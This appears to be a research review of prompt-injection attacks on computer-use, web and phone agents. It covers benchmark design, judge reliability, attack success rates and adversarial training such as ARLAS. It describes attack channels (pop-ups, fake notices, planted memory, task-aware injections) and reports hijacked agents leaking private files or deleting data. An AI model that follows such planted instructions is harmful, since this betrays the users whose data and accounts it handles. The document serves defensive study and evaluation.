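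Injected text can't manipulate a state check, but it could manipulate a model judge, which has to read the run and usually sees the injected text there. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an especially effective injection might hijack the judge as well as the agent, in which case scoring would be least accurate for the most dangerous attacks.

A check of the application's final state can miss attacks that leave the application unchanged, such as getting the agent to open a web address that carries private data to the attacker. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which compares 13 models in AgentDojo, determines success from both the final state and the record of the agent's function calls. Attempts are harder to check with code because an agent can begin a harmful action in many ways, so Liao and colleagues use a model judge to measure the attempt rate and programs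 to measure attack success.

A model judge can be badly wrong about whether attacks succeeded, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Hofer and colleagues compared a judge based on GPT-5-mini with AgentDojo's state checks. The judge caught every successful attack but also counted many failed attacks as successes. Of the successes it reported, 52% were real for attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 29% for attacks on GPT-5. Its counts would therefore have been nearly double the true number for Qwen and more than triple for GPT-5. The judge was given only the agent's first response and scored its intent, so it had less evidence than a judge that reads the full run.

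Judges have done better with complete records. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests computer-use agents against instructions shown on the screen, compared a majority vote of several models with hand labels for 100 runs. The vote matched the labels in 98 runs on whether the agent attempted the attacker's goal and in 95 on whether it achieved it. This comparison doesn't measure how the judges would handle text written to manipulate them.

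Some researchers give their judges extra protection. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tells its judge that certain notices in the tool results are forgeries, which helps only if the researchers know in advance what the forgeries look like. *LivePI* gives its judge evidence from deterministic checks along with the record of the run, and tells it not to count the mere appearance of an injection as a success. A state check is the safer basis for the attack success rate where one is possible. A judge is more useful for scoring attempts, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

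### A script that never looks at the screen

Even a perfect checker can produce a misleading score if the environment never changes. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran a frontier model on a benchmark and saved one successful sequence of clicks and keystrokes for each task it solved. Their agent, a script of about one megabyte, then replayed those sequences without any input from the screen.

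On OSWorld, the script effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the recordings, completing 71.1% of the tasks to the model's 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script completed 41.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had produced the recordings for that benchmark, completed 32.7%. The MobileWorld comparison covers only 96 of the 201 tasks, mostly because the researchers couldn't run the others reliably.

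The script does well because it keeps only the successes. If a model solves task i with probability pᵢ and the researcher records k independent attempts, the chance of obtaining at least one successful recording is

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

If a task always starts from the same state and the software always responds in the same way, replaying a recording of one successful attempt will work every time. A model that solves a task half the time therefore has a 94% chance of producing a working script within four attempts. Averaged over all tasks, this probability is pass@k, a common score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. D'Oro and colleagues argue against using pass@k for computer-use agents, because a user needs the first attempt to work and a failed one may already have changed the application.

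They didn't test prompt injection, but their argument applies to it. A script recorded in clean runs would never read a planted instruction. As long as the planted text didn't move any buttons, the script would have a high completion rate under attack and an attack success rate of zero, so it would look like an excellent defence on the usual measures. A model that had memorised parts of a fixed benchmark during training could gain some of the same advantage.

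D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld, a set of 15 simulated phone applications, to prevent replay by varying the task details, stored data, visual theme and starting screen. The script's success rate fell to 6.9% on DigiWorld, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.7%. The script still completed a few tasks, such as logging out, where the button stays in one place.

Variation can also create broken tasks, such as a payment larger than the account balance. Before an agent sees any combination, DigiWorld's software therefore checks that the task is possible, its data are consistent and it isn't already complete. D'Oro and colleagues say OpenApps has enough variation but lacks such automatic checks. In an injection test, the checks should also cover the attacker's goal. For example, if a profile is already public, the test can't show whether the agent followed an injected instruction to make it public.

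*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses fixed data and fully deterministic sites so that every agent faces the same conditions. Researchers can vary the environment and still compare agents fairly by drawing many configurations at random, recording each one, and using the same configuration for a clean run and the matching attacked run. In DigiWorld, success rates differed by 9 to 21 percentage points on average between configurations that differed in only one feature, depending on the model and the feature. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that small changes to the interface or context can also double an attack's success rate.

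### Error bars

In the invented example, the agent forwarded the tax document in 12 of 100 attacked runs. Another 100 runs would probably give a somewhat different number. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for expressing this uncertainty. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

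If attacks succeed in 12 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 7% to 20%. A second agent with 8 successful attacks in 100 runs would have a lower observed rate, but the test would not establish that it was safer.

If an attack succeeds in none of 100 independent runs, its true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, all 100 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The simplest textbook confidence interval, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), misses this uncertainty because its width is zero when the observed rate p is zero.

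The Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent. If the 100 runs were 10 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and all 12 successes came from two tasks, the researcher would have learned much less about other tasks than the interval implies. D'Oro and colleagues address this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the tasks, the configurations within each task, and the runs within each configuration, recalculating the score each time.

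AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a write-up of a talk by D'Oro, describes a test of a resampling method for estimating the uncertainty in an agent's score. The test used a simulation where the researchers knew the true score, with 15 applications, 8 tasks per application, 27 configurations per task and 3 runs per configuration. When the researchers resampled only runs, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time. Also resampling configurations raised this to 56%, and resampling tasks as well raised it to about 95%.

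A low rate per attack can become a high risk over time. If each exposure to an injection has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent exposures is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Attack success rates based on repeated attempts are not comparable with rates per run. Liao and colleagues ran each case three times in their main tests and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. By that rule, an agent with an independent 12% risk in each run would score about 32%. Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, makes an agent look more dependable than it is. A similar count is useful for measuring attacks, though, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

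Real exposures to injections are rarely independent, and an average success rate can hide how the successes are spread across tasks. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 with injections tailored to a single task and with general ones written for many tasks. The tailored injections succeeded in 4.5% of runs and the general ones in 4.7%. But over four attempts, the tailored injections succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, and the general ones on 30%.

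## How often do agents follow planted instructions in simulated interfaces?

Agents tested in early 2025 often began to follow planted instructions but seldom finished carrying them out. Newer agents operate software better, and some complete attacks that earlier agents would have failed to finish.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

In *WASP* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user of the copied GitLab or Reddit site who can open an issue or write a post or comment, but can't change the page's layout or anyone else's text. *WASP* includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, adding a stranger as its owner, or changing the email address on the user's account. It pairs each goal with two easy user tasks on the same site, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue, and plants each instruction in two ways, in plain text and inside a link's address, which makes 21 × 2 ×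 2 = 84 cases.

Agents abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker in up to 86% of cases, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Both figures are for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), working from screenshots, began to follow the attacker in 54% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 4%. For GPT-4o (May 2024), working from the accessibility tree, the rates were 32% and 1%. A model judge determined whether each agent had begun to follow the attacker, and state checks determined whether it had achieved the attacker's goal.

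Most hijacked agents failed to achieve the attacker's goal because they operated the sites poorly. When the researchers labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that it often clicked on irrelevant parts of the page even when its written reasoning showed that it was pursuing the attacker's goal. Without any attack, the agents completed only 2% to 21% of WebArena tasks from the same two sites. The researchers warned that hijacking might become more effective as agents improved.

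Liao and colleagues have since tested more capable agents. Their sandbox connects an Ubuntu desktop to a forum, a chat service and a shared file store, so an instruction planted on the web can lead the agent to damage the desktop or send out a private file. They combined 9 user tasks with 24 attacker goals and 4 variations in wording, for 864 cases. In the main tests, the agent starts on the page that contains the injection.

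GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92% of these cases and achieved it in 66%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted it in 64% and achieved it in 43%. OpenAI's Operator (January 2025) had the lowest rates, 14% and 8%, assuming an attentive user who stops the run whenever its injection monitor raises an alarm or it asks permission for a harmful step. With a user who approves everything, the rates were 48% and 31%.

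The gap between attempts and successes depended on how many steps the attack required. No agent in the main tests leaked a private file through the forum or the file store, although GPT-4o tried to in 88% of the forum cases. When the goal was to tamper with data on the desktop, which often takes a single command, GPT-4o succeeded in at least 90% of cases on each platform.

In the latest version of the paper, Liao and colleagues also ran newer Claude models on the same 50 high-risk tasks as in their earlier full runs, again from the normal starting point. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) carried out the attack in 48% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) in 60%, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 83%, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 50%.

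Opus 4.5 rarely failed at navigation or botched the attacker's task, and it identified the injection in only 3 of the 46 tasks with a recorded result. Opus 4.6 identified the injection in 25 of 50 tasks and continued with only the legitimate steps. It completed the attack in the other 25, so none of its runs ended in a navigation failure or a botched attack. Its 50% attack success rate therefore reflects its resistance to the injections, whereas the same rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the earlier tests was partly due to incompetence.

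The 95% Wilson intervals are about 69% to 91% for Opus 4.5 and 37% to 63% for Opus 4.6, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither rate applies to the full set of 864 cases.

### Instructions displayed on the screen

*VPI-Bench* has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The planted instruction appears in a pop-up advertisement on the first three and in an ordinary message on the other two. The instruction is both visible on the screen and in the page's code, so it can reach agents that read either one. The attacker's goals include uploading private files, deleting data and sending messages.

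The researchers tested six models in Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents. They also tested two Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use framework, which gives an agent access to files and the command line as well as a browser. The table shows attack success rates for five of these eight agents, averaged over three runs. GPT-5 is the newest model in the study.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
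|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025), browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), browser | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), browser | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |

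These browser agents nearly always obeyed the pop-ups. The researchers attribute the computer-use agents' lower rates to Anthropic's defences, which combine training against injections with a protective layer in the framework. But the two groups faced different cases, 87 for the browser agents and 219 for the computer-use agents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both groups, so its training is unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and 32% on Amazon. On Messenger, the model did worse in Anthropic's framework, but this reversal could be chance because there were only 23 Messenger cases in total.

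Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the pop-ups as attacks in 64% of its Booking cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 17%. Both models recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks in email, where requests from strangers are normal.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on 492 risky tasks in a virtual machine. Only some of the tasks involve planted instructions. In 50 "induced text" tasks, a misleading warning or notification appears on the screen. On average, the models intended to follow it in 90% of these tasks and did so in 89%. In 23 "note injection" tasks, the agent opens a file that contains harmful instructions. On average, the models intended to follow them in 41% of these tasks and did so in 33%. Yang and colleagues classify the note tasks as risks that originate with the user, so some may not represent attacks by a third party.

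The 89% comes from tasks that Yang and colleagues selected after repeated trials. They kept mainly the tasks that often triggered the risk, and made the risk easier to trigger in some of them. The result shows that agents readily believe certain on-screen notices, but it isn't an estimate of how often a typical notice would mislead them.

*OS-Harm* (2025) contains 150 tasks on the OSWorld desktop, divided among harmful user requests, prompt injections and the model's own mistakes. Paper Notes' summary of the study, also titled *OS-Harm*, reports a 20% compliance rate for basic injections. Maxim AI's *OS-HARM* attributes that rate to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and adds that some instructions planted in emails worked about half the time. The study used a model to judge safety, and its verdicts matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

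### Attacks on phone agents

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) plants instructions in 13 real Android applications running in an emulator. Its 142 tasks hide the instructions in emails, text messages, web pages, social media posts, stored documents and the output of external tools. A program checks the final state of the phone, and a model judge handles cases that the program can't settle.

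Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent carries out any part of the harmful action, and they exclude runs in which the agent never reached the injection. The last column of the table gives a stricter measure, the share of all 142 tasks in which the agent completed the attack.

| Agent | Runs that reached the injection | Attack success rate as reported | Complete attacks, all tasks |
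|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 130 | 66.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (February 2026) | 124 | 51.6% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 118 | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 120 | 47.5% | 28.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B (February 2026) | 106 | 44.3% | 27.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B (December 2025) | 89 | 40.4% | 20.4% |

The agents rank in the same order under both rules, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls by 19 percentage points. Each of the four general-purpose models at the top was more likely to carry out at least part of an attack than to resist it and finish the user's task. The two models at the bottom, which their developers trained specifically to operate interfaces, missed the injection most often. Excluding those runs keeps agents from scoring better because they got lost, but it also means each agent's rate covers a different set of tasks.

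*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses still screenshots instead of working applications. An image-editing model took 96 screenshots from ten popular phone applications and added planted text to places such as reviews, comments and profiles, matching the application's own style. This produced 1,111 altered versions. Each test shows an agent one of these with a harmless user goal and asks for the next action. The attack succeeds if the agent chooses the action the attacker wanted.

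The five models tested had attack success rates between 23% and 30%. GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) had the highest rate, and Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), one of three Qwen3-VL sizes tested, had the lowest. Success depended much more on the attacker's goal than on the model. Planted instructions to wait or follow a link were among the most effective, succeeding up to 88% of the time, depending on the goal and model. Instructions to tap a different button or follow another account succeeded about a fifth of the time.

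Guo and colleagues measured susceptibility at one moment, whereas Chen and colleagues measured what had happened to the phone by the end of the run. A single wrong tap may do no lasting harm, and a later step could correct it. Guo and colleagues also had no matched clean runs, so they can't tell how many of the wrong taps were ordinary mistakes that happened to suit the attacker.

### Text against images

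Agents that receive both a screenshot and an accessibility tree can be attacked through either one. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes before training an agent to resist such attacks. The study used 125 MiniWoB++ tasks and added invented private data to each user's request. One copy of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from March 2025, acted as the agent, and another wrote attacks meant to make it reveal the data.

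The attacker always generated a full alteration of the page, such as a fake error message with a form. The researchers then controlled which parts of the altered page the agent received. The agent saw the altered tree with a clean screenshot in the text-only condition, and the reverse in the image-only condition. They ran each task eight times, for 1,000 episodes per condition.

| What the attacker altered | Agent finished the task safely | Attacker obtained the data |
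|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.9% | – |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

The gap of about 10 points between text and images is roughly five times its standard error, if the episodes are treated as independent. Altering both added another 1.3 points, which chance could easily explain. The attacks disrupted the user's task equally in all three conditions, so the conditions differed in how often the disrupted agent also gave up the data.

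Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training covers mostly text, leaving models less prepared for deception in pictures. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't test it. A large fake dialog box might attract more attention in a picture than as a few lines in a long list of elements. The agent was also weak, finishing barely a third of its tasks without an attack. The attacker knew the user's task and could add forms anywhere on the page.

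Two other benchmarks had similar results. In WASP, GPT-4o began to follow the attacker's instructions in 32% of cases when it received only the accessibility tree and in 43% when it also received a screenshot with the elements marked. Liao and colleagues found that agents using accessibility trees could be less vulnerable than those using screenshots, but sometimes completed fewer of the users' tasks. Removing the screenshot may therefore reduce the attack success rate partly by making the agent less capable.

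### Which injections agents adopt

Agents are more likely to follow a planted instruction when it resembles what the user asked for. VPI-Bench tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tasks in the same kind of mailbox. The agent attempted the attacker's goal in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to the harmless emails, and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so a planted request to send something looks like part of the task.

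This result comes from one model on one platform, and the two tasks differ in other ways besides how closely they resemble the attack. An agent that is writing replies already has a message window open, which makes the attack easier to begin. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different setting, where the attacker plants a goal in an agent's stored memory. Across 1,200 runs, agents attempted or carried out the planted goal 79% of the time when it was close to the user's task and 12% of the time when it was not. The gap appeared in every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from February 2026.

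An attacker who knows the user's task can present the harmful step as a requirement of that task. In WASP, attacks diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of cases when the attacker knew the task and in 32% when the attacker did not. For GPT-4o, the rates were 23% and 7%. Both agents had a warning against injections in these tests.

The channel also seems to matter. Liao and colleagues found that attacks worked best in the chat service. They suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending a file is more natural in a chat. On phones, Chen and colleagues found that emails and text messages worked against all the general-purpose agents, while instructions in the output of external tools worked least often. Neither study varied the channel while keeping the wording and task the same, so trust in the sender remains a plausible guess.

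Guo and colleagues found no relationship between how realistic an altered screenshot was and how many agents it fooled. They had a language model rate the realism of 200 altered screenshots and compared each rating with the share of the five agents that the screenshot fooled. The rank correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship. Screenshots that fooled most agents had the same average realism, 4.29 out of 5, as those that fooled few or none.

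Guo and colleagues conclude that a filter for visual quality couldn't stop these attacks, since it would remove successful and unsuccessful ones at about the same rate. They also tried a classifier that looked for signs of editing. It flagged 59% of the altered screenshots, but also 36% of the clean ones. The researchers had already corrected or discarded the worst forgeries, so the correlation shows only that realism made little difference among fairly realistic images. The realism ratings are also noisy, which tends to hide a weak relationship.

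### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest defence is to add a warning to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, but its effects have been inconsistent. In WASP, GPT-4o working from the accessibility tree began to follow the attacker in 32% of cases without a warning and 17% with one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell only from 54% to 50%, and the rate of completed attacks stayed at 4%.

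VPI-Bench tested a warning on four agents across all five platforms. The attack success rate fell for some combinations of agent and platform and rose for others, with no clear overall benefit. Liao and colleagues added a warning on 50 high-risk tasks they had chosen, and attacks still succeeded about half the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the unsupervised Operator.

Chen and colleagues found that a warning had a larger effect on phones, but most of the effect came from agents that resisted the attack without finishing the user's task. With the warning, the attack success rate against Qwen3.5 fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. The number of runs in which it resisted but didn't finish the task rose from 2 to 20, while the number in which it resisted and finished rose only from 58 to 60. Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) showed the same pattern. The attack success rate against it fell from 57.9%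 to 41.5%, and its unfinished runs rose from 5 to 19.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results range from 4% to 100% across several of these benchmarks. None of the tests below added a warning.

| Test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *WASP* | Attacker's goal fully achieved | 3.6% |
| *WASP* | Agent diverted from the user's task | 53.6% |
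| Liao and colleagues, starting at the injected page | Goal achieved in at least one of three runs | 42.9% |
| *VPI-Bench*, computer use | Goal achieved, according to model judges | 16.7% to 46.2%, by platform |
| *VPI-Bench*, browser | Goal achieved, according to model judges | 16.7% to 100%, by platform |
| Yang and colleagues, notices on screen | Risk triggered at any step | 94.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, instructions in files | Risk triggered at any step | 34.8% |

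The model is the same throughout, so the results vary mainly because of the tests and the software that connects the model to the computer. Attackers in WASP could only post text as ordinary users, while those in VPI-Bench also controlled pop-up advertisements. Their goals ranged from a single click to a theft that required several applications. Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk, whereas WASP combined every attacker's goal with every user task on the same site.

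Reported success rates also differ because studies score attacks differently. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, whose official check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal in full. If an agent sends money to the attacker's account but writes the wrong subject line, the check records a failed attack. Chen and colleagues would count the same transfer as a partial success, which would raise the attack success rate.

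The original WASP attacks no longer work on recent models, so a new agent with a rate near zero on them may still be vulnerable to other attacks. The newest agents tested in any of these interface benchmarks date from February 2026, so none of the published rates describes current frontier models.

Comparisons are more reliable within one benchmark, where agents face the same cases under the same rule, but small changes in the set-up can still alter the result. The WASP researchers tested o1 with the description of its browser tools in two different kinds of privileged message. o1 was diverted in 86% of cases with one and 58% with the other. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) in AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with the default prompt, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked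 details. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act.

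## Can an agent learn to resist by training against an attacker in working web pages?

Training can change how a model responds to planted instructions, whereas a warning in the system prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. Early training used injections researchers had prepared in advance. Since 2025, several groups have turned to adversarial training, in which a second model learns to write attacks that defeat the agent while the agent learns to resist them.

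### Injections fixed in advance

The instruction hierarchy, which ranks web pages below the user, began as a training method. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took existing web-browsing examples, had an attacker model insert instructions into the search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would have without them, an approach they called "context ignorance". The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for confusing the original model. Its training ended before the defence training began, so it never trained against a model that had learned to resist.

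Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page as hostile, which wouldn't suit a user who wants the agent to follow an installation guide. The trained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) put the developer's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers. A filter removes those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. They trained Llama and Mistral models on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the model had to ignore. Every hand-written attack they tried then succeeded less than 2% of the time. A stronger attack searches for effective text using the model's gradients, which show how a change of wording affects the output. It still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama, down from 97%. The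 training had included no attacks of that kind.

Hashmi and colleagues explain that SecAlign (2025) trains the model to prefer a response that answers the legitimate instruction over one that answers the injection. The injections still come from a set that doesn't change during training.

Training on fixed examples may teach a model to recognise certain wordings without teaching it whose instructions to follow. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such training on tool-calling agents, which read text and have no screen. Training Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on fixed attack templates reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%. An adaptive attacker, which rewrites its injections in response to what the agent does, still succeeded in 31.0% of cases, down from 41.3%. With a different learning algorithm, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell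 only to 39.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign, an openly released 8B model trained with the SecAlign method. The adaptive attacker succeeded against it in only 9.7% of cases. But the model completed 13.4% of the tasks when there was no attack, so much of its apparent safety may be due to its inability to carry out tasks.

### Does practice at ordinary tasks help?

Special training would matter less if agents became harder to divert simply by getting better at their work. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from *AnTrap*, a benchmark of 236 Android tasks disrupted in ten ways. Some disruptions change the screen, for example by adding an unexpected window or preventing an image from loading. Others redirect the agent's click, feed it an outdated observation, freeze the screen or trap it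 in a loop. The user's task always remains possible.

Gan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two open 7B models, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS-1.5, on the tasks without disruptions. GUI-Owl's success rate on those tasks rose from 63.1% to 69.9%, and UI-TARS's rose from 29.7% to 36.0%. Their average success rates across the ten kinds of disruption rose less, from 47.7% to 48.9% for GUI-Owl and from 21.8% to 23.1% for UI-TARS, so the training widened the gap between normal and disrupted conditions.

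They also made ten training runs with disruptions, one for each kind, for each model. The table shows some of the results for GUI-Owl. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Disruption during the test | Untrained | Trained on ordinary tasks | Trained with this disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of the ten runs) |
| Unexpected window or alert | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
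| Click lands in the wrong place | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| Frozen screen | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
| Repeating loop | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Training with disruptions helped when a single step went wrong, but hardly at all when the agent had to notice that several steps had made no progress. Gan and colleagues conclude that the agents rely too much on the current screen and too little on their history. Each run used the same kind of disruption in training and testing, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds.

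These disruptions aren't prompt injections, because nobody is trying to make the agent do anything in particular. An unexpected window is the most similar to an injection, and the agent needed practice with such windows to learn to handle them.

### How ARLAS trains an agent and an attacker together

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, a method that trains two language models, an agent and an attacker, on BrowserGym's web tasks. The agent reads the page's accessibility tree and acts on the page. Its prompt contains invented private data, such as an address and a password, which the attacker tries to make it reveal. A program searches the agent's actions for any part of this data.

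Training begins with imitation, because small models rarely succeed in either role and would have few successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues had larger models play both sides in 10,000 episodes, or complete attempts at a task. They kept the episodes in which either side achieved its goal, and trained each small model to reproduce the successful moves for its role. Gemma 3 12B learned from Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen3 14B learned from Qwen3 32B.

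The two small models then play against each other. At every turn, the attacker reads the task and the page and writes an injection, which the software inserts at a random line of the page's text. The agent reads the altered page and chooses an action, and the browser carries it out. An episode lasts at most five turns. This attacker has an easier job than a stranger posting a review, since it is given the user's task, can write on any page, and can change its message after each action.

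Both models receive their rewards only when the episode ends:

| How the episode ends | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reveals private data | −1 | +1 |
| Agent completes the task without revealing data | +1 | −1 |
| Task fails or runs out of turns, with no data revealed | −1 | −1 |

This game isn't strictly zero-sum, though Wang and colleagues call it that. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other's loss, but the rewards in the last row add up to −2. Neither side earns anything if the attack spoils the task but the data stays safe.

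### Why the agent has no reason to abort

The last row discourages the agent from aborting. Suppose that the agent notices suspicious text and has a probability q of finishing the task safely if it carries on. Every other outcome earns −1, so its expected reward for continuing is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

Aborting earns −1, so continuing is better whenever q is above zero. This favours refusing the injection over aborting, but it also favours continuing when q is 1% and a leak is almost certain. An agent trained this way has no incentive to stop, even when stopping is the only safe choice.

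In CoER, Zhang and colleagues chose rewards that distinguish these cases. Their agent earns +1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for leaving it unfinished without harm, and −1 if the attack succeeds. With q again as the chance of safe completion and ℓ as the chance of a successful attack, continuing beats stopping when

q − ℓ − 0.2(1 − q − ℓ) > −0.2,

which simplifies to q > ⅔ℓ. The agent should therefore stop if a successful attack is more than one and a half times as likely as safe completion. Zhang and colleagues describe their game as general-sum, meaning that the two sides' rewards needn't cancel out.

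### Learning from a group of attempts

A reward at the end of an episode doesn't show whether the result was good for that particular task. ARLAS handles this with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward.

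Suppose four attempts earn +1, −1, −1 and −1. Their mean is −0.5 and their standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.866. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1.5/0.866 ≈ 1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.5/0.866 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes everything the agent wrote in the successful attempt more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed attempts somewhat less likely. A sensible click in a failed attempt also becomes less likely, but over many groups such clicks should appear more often in successful attempts. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting far from the imitation-trained model keep the changes gradual.

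More generally, if a share p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). ARLAS uses 16 attempts per task, so a single success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. A rare success therefore strongly influences what the agent learns.

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This explains why the imitation stage matters, and why Wang and colleagues excluded tasks that their larger Gemma model could seldom solve. It also adds to the problem with aborting. If eight attempts leak data and eight abort, all 16 earn −1, so the agent doesn't learn that aborting was safer.

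The attacker learns from its own rewards in the same way.

### Keeping the old attackers

An agent that always trains against the newest attacker may forget how to resist earlier attacks. It could learn to resist fake error messages, then lose that skill while learning to resist fake requests from colleagues. If the attacker then returned to error messages, the agent would have to relearn how to resist them.

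ARLAS avoids this cycle by saving every version of the attacker and training the agent against one of them, chosen uniformly at random, in each episode. The attacker always trains against the newest agent, because training against older ones would let it earn rewards with attacks that no longer work.

### What ARLAS achieved

On BrowserGym tasks that neither model had seen in training, later agents leaked less data to a given attacker, and later attackers extracted more from a given agent. When Wang and colleagues paired each Gemma agent with the attacker from the same stage, the attack success rate rose as training went on, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. Even so, the agent's task success stayed fairly steady.

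Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on AgentDojo, where both the tasks and the attacks were new to the agents. They compared ARLAS with SPAG and automated red-teaming. SPAG, adapted from training in text games, pits only the latest agent against the latest attacker and uses a different learning objective. Automated red-teaming uses an attacker that revises its messages but doesn't learn.

| Model and training | Attack success rate | User's task completed |
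|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, automated red-teaming | 6.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARLAS without old attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained only on tasks | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, ARLAS | 1.4% | 31.2% |

The improvements are small. On AgentDojo's original 629 cases, they would amount to about six fewer successful attacks for Gemma and about one fewer for Qwen. Both models began with low attack success rates, which left little room for improvement, and both completed less than a third of the tasks.

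The agent trained only on tasks was about as vulnerable as the untrained model on BrowserGym and slightly more vulnerable on AgentDojo. This comparison tests ordinary practice more directly than AnTrap does, because the disruptions are real injections.

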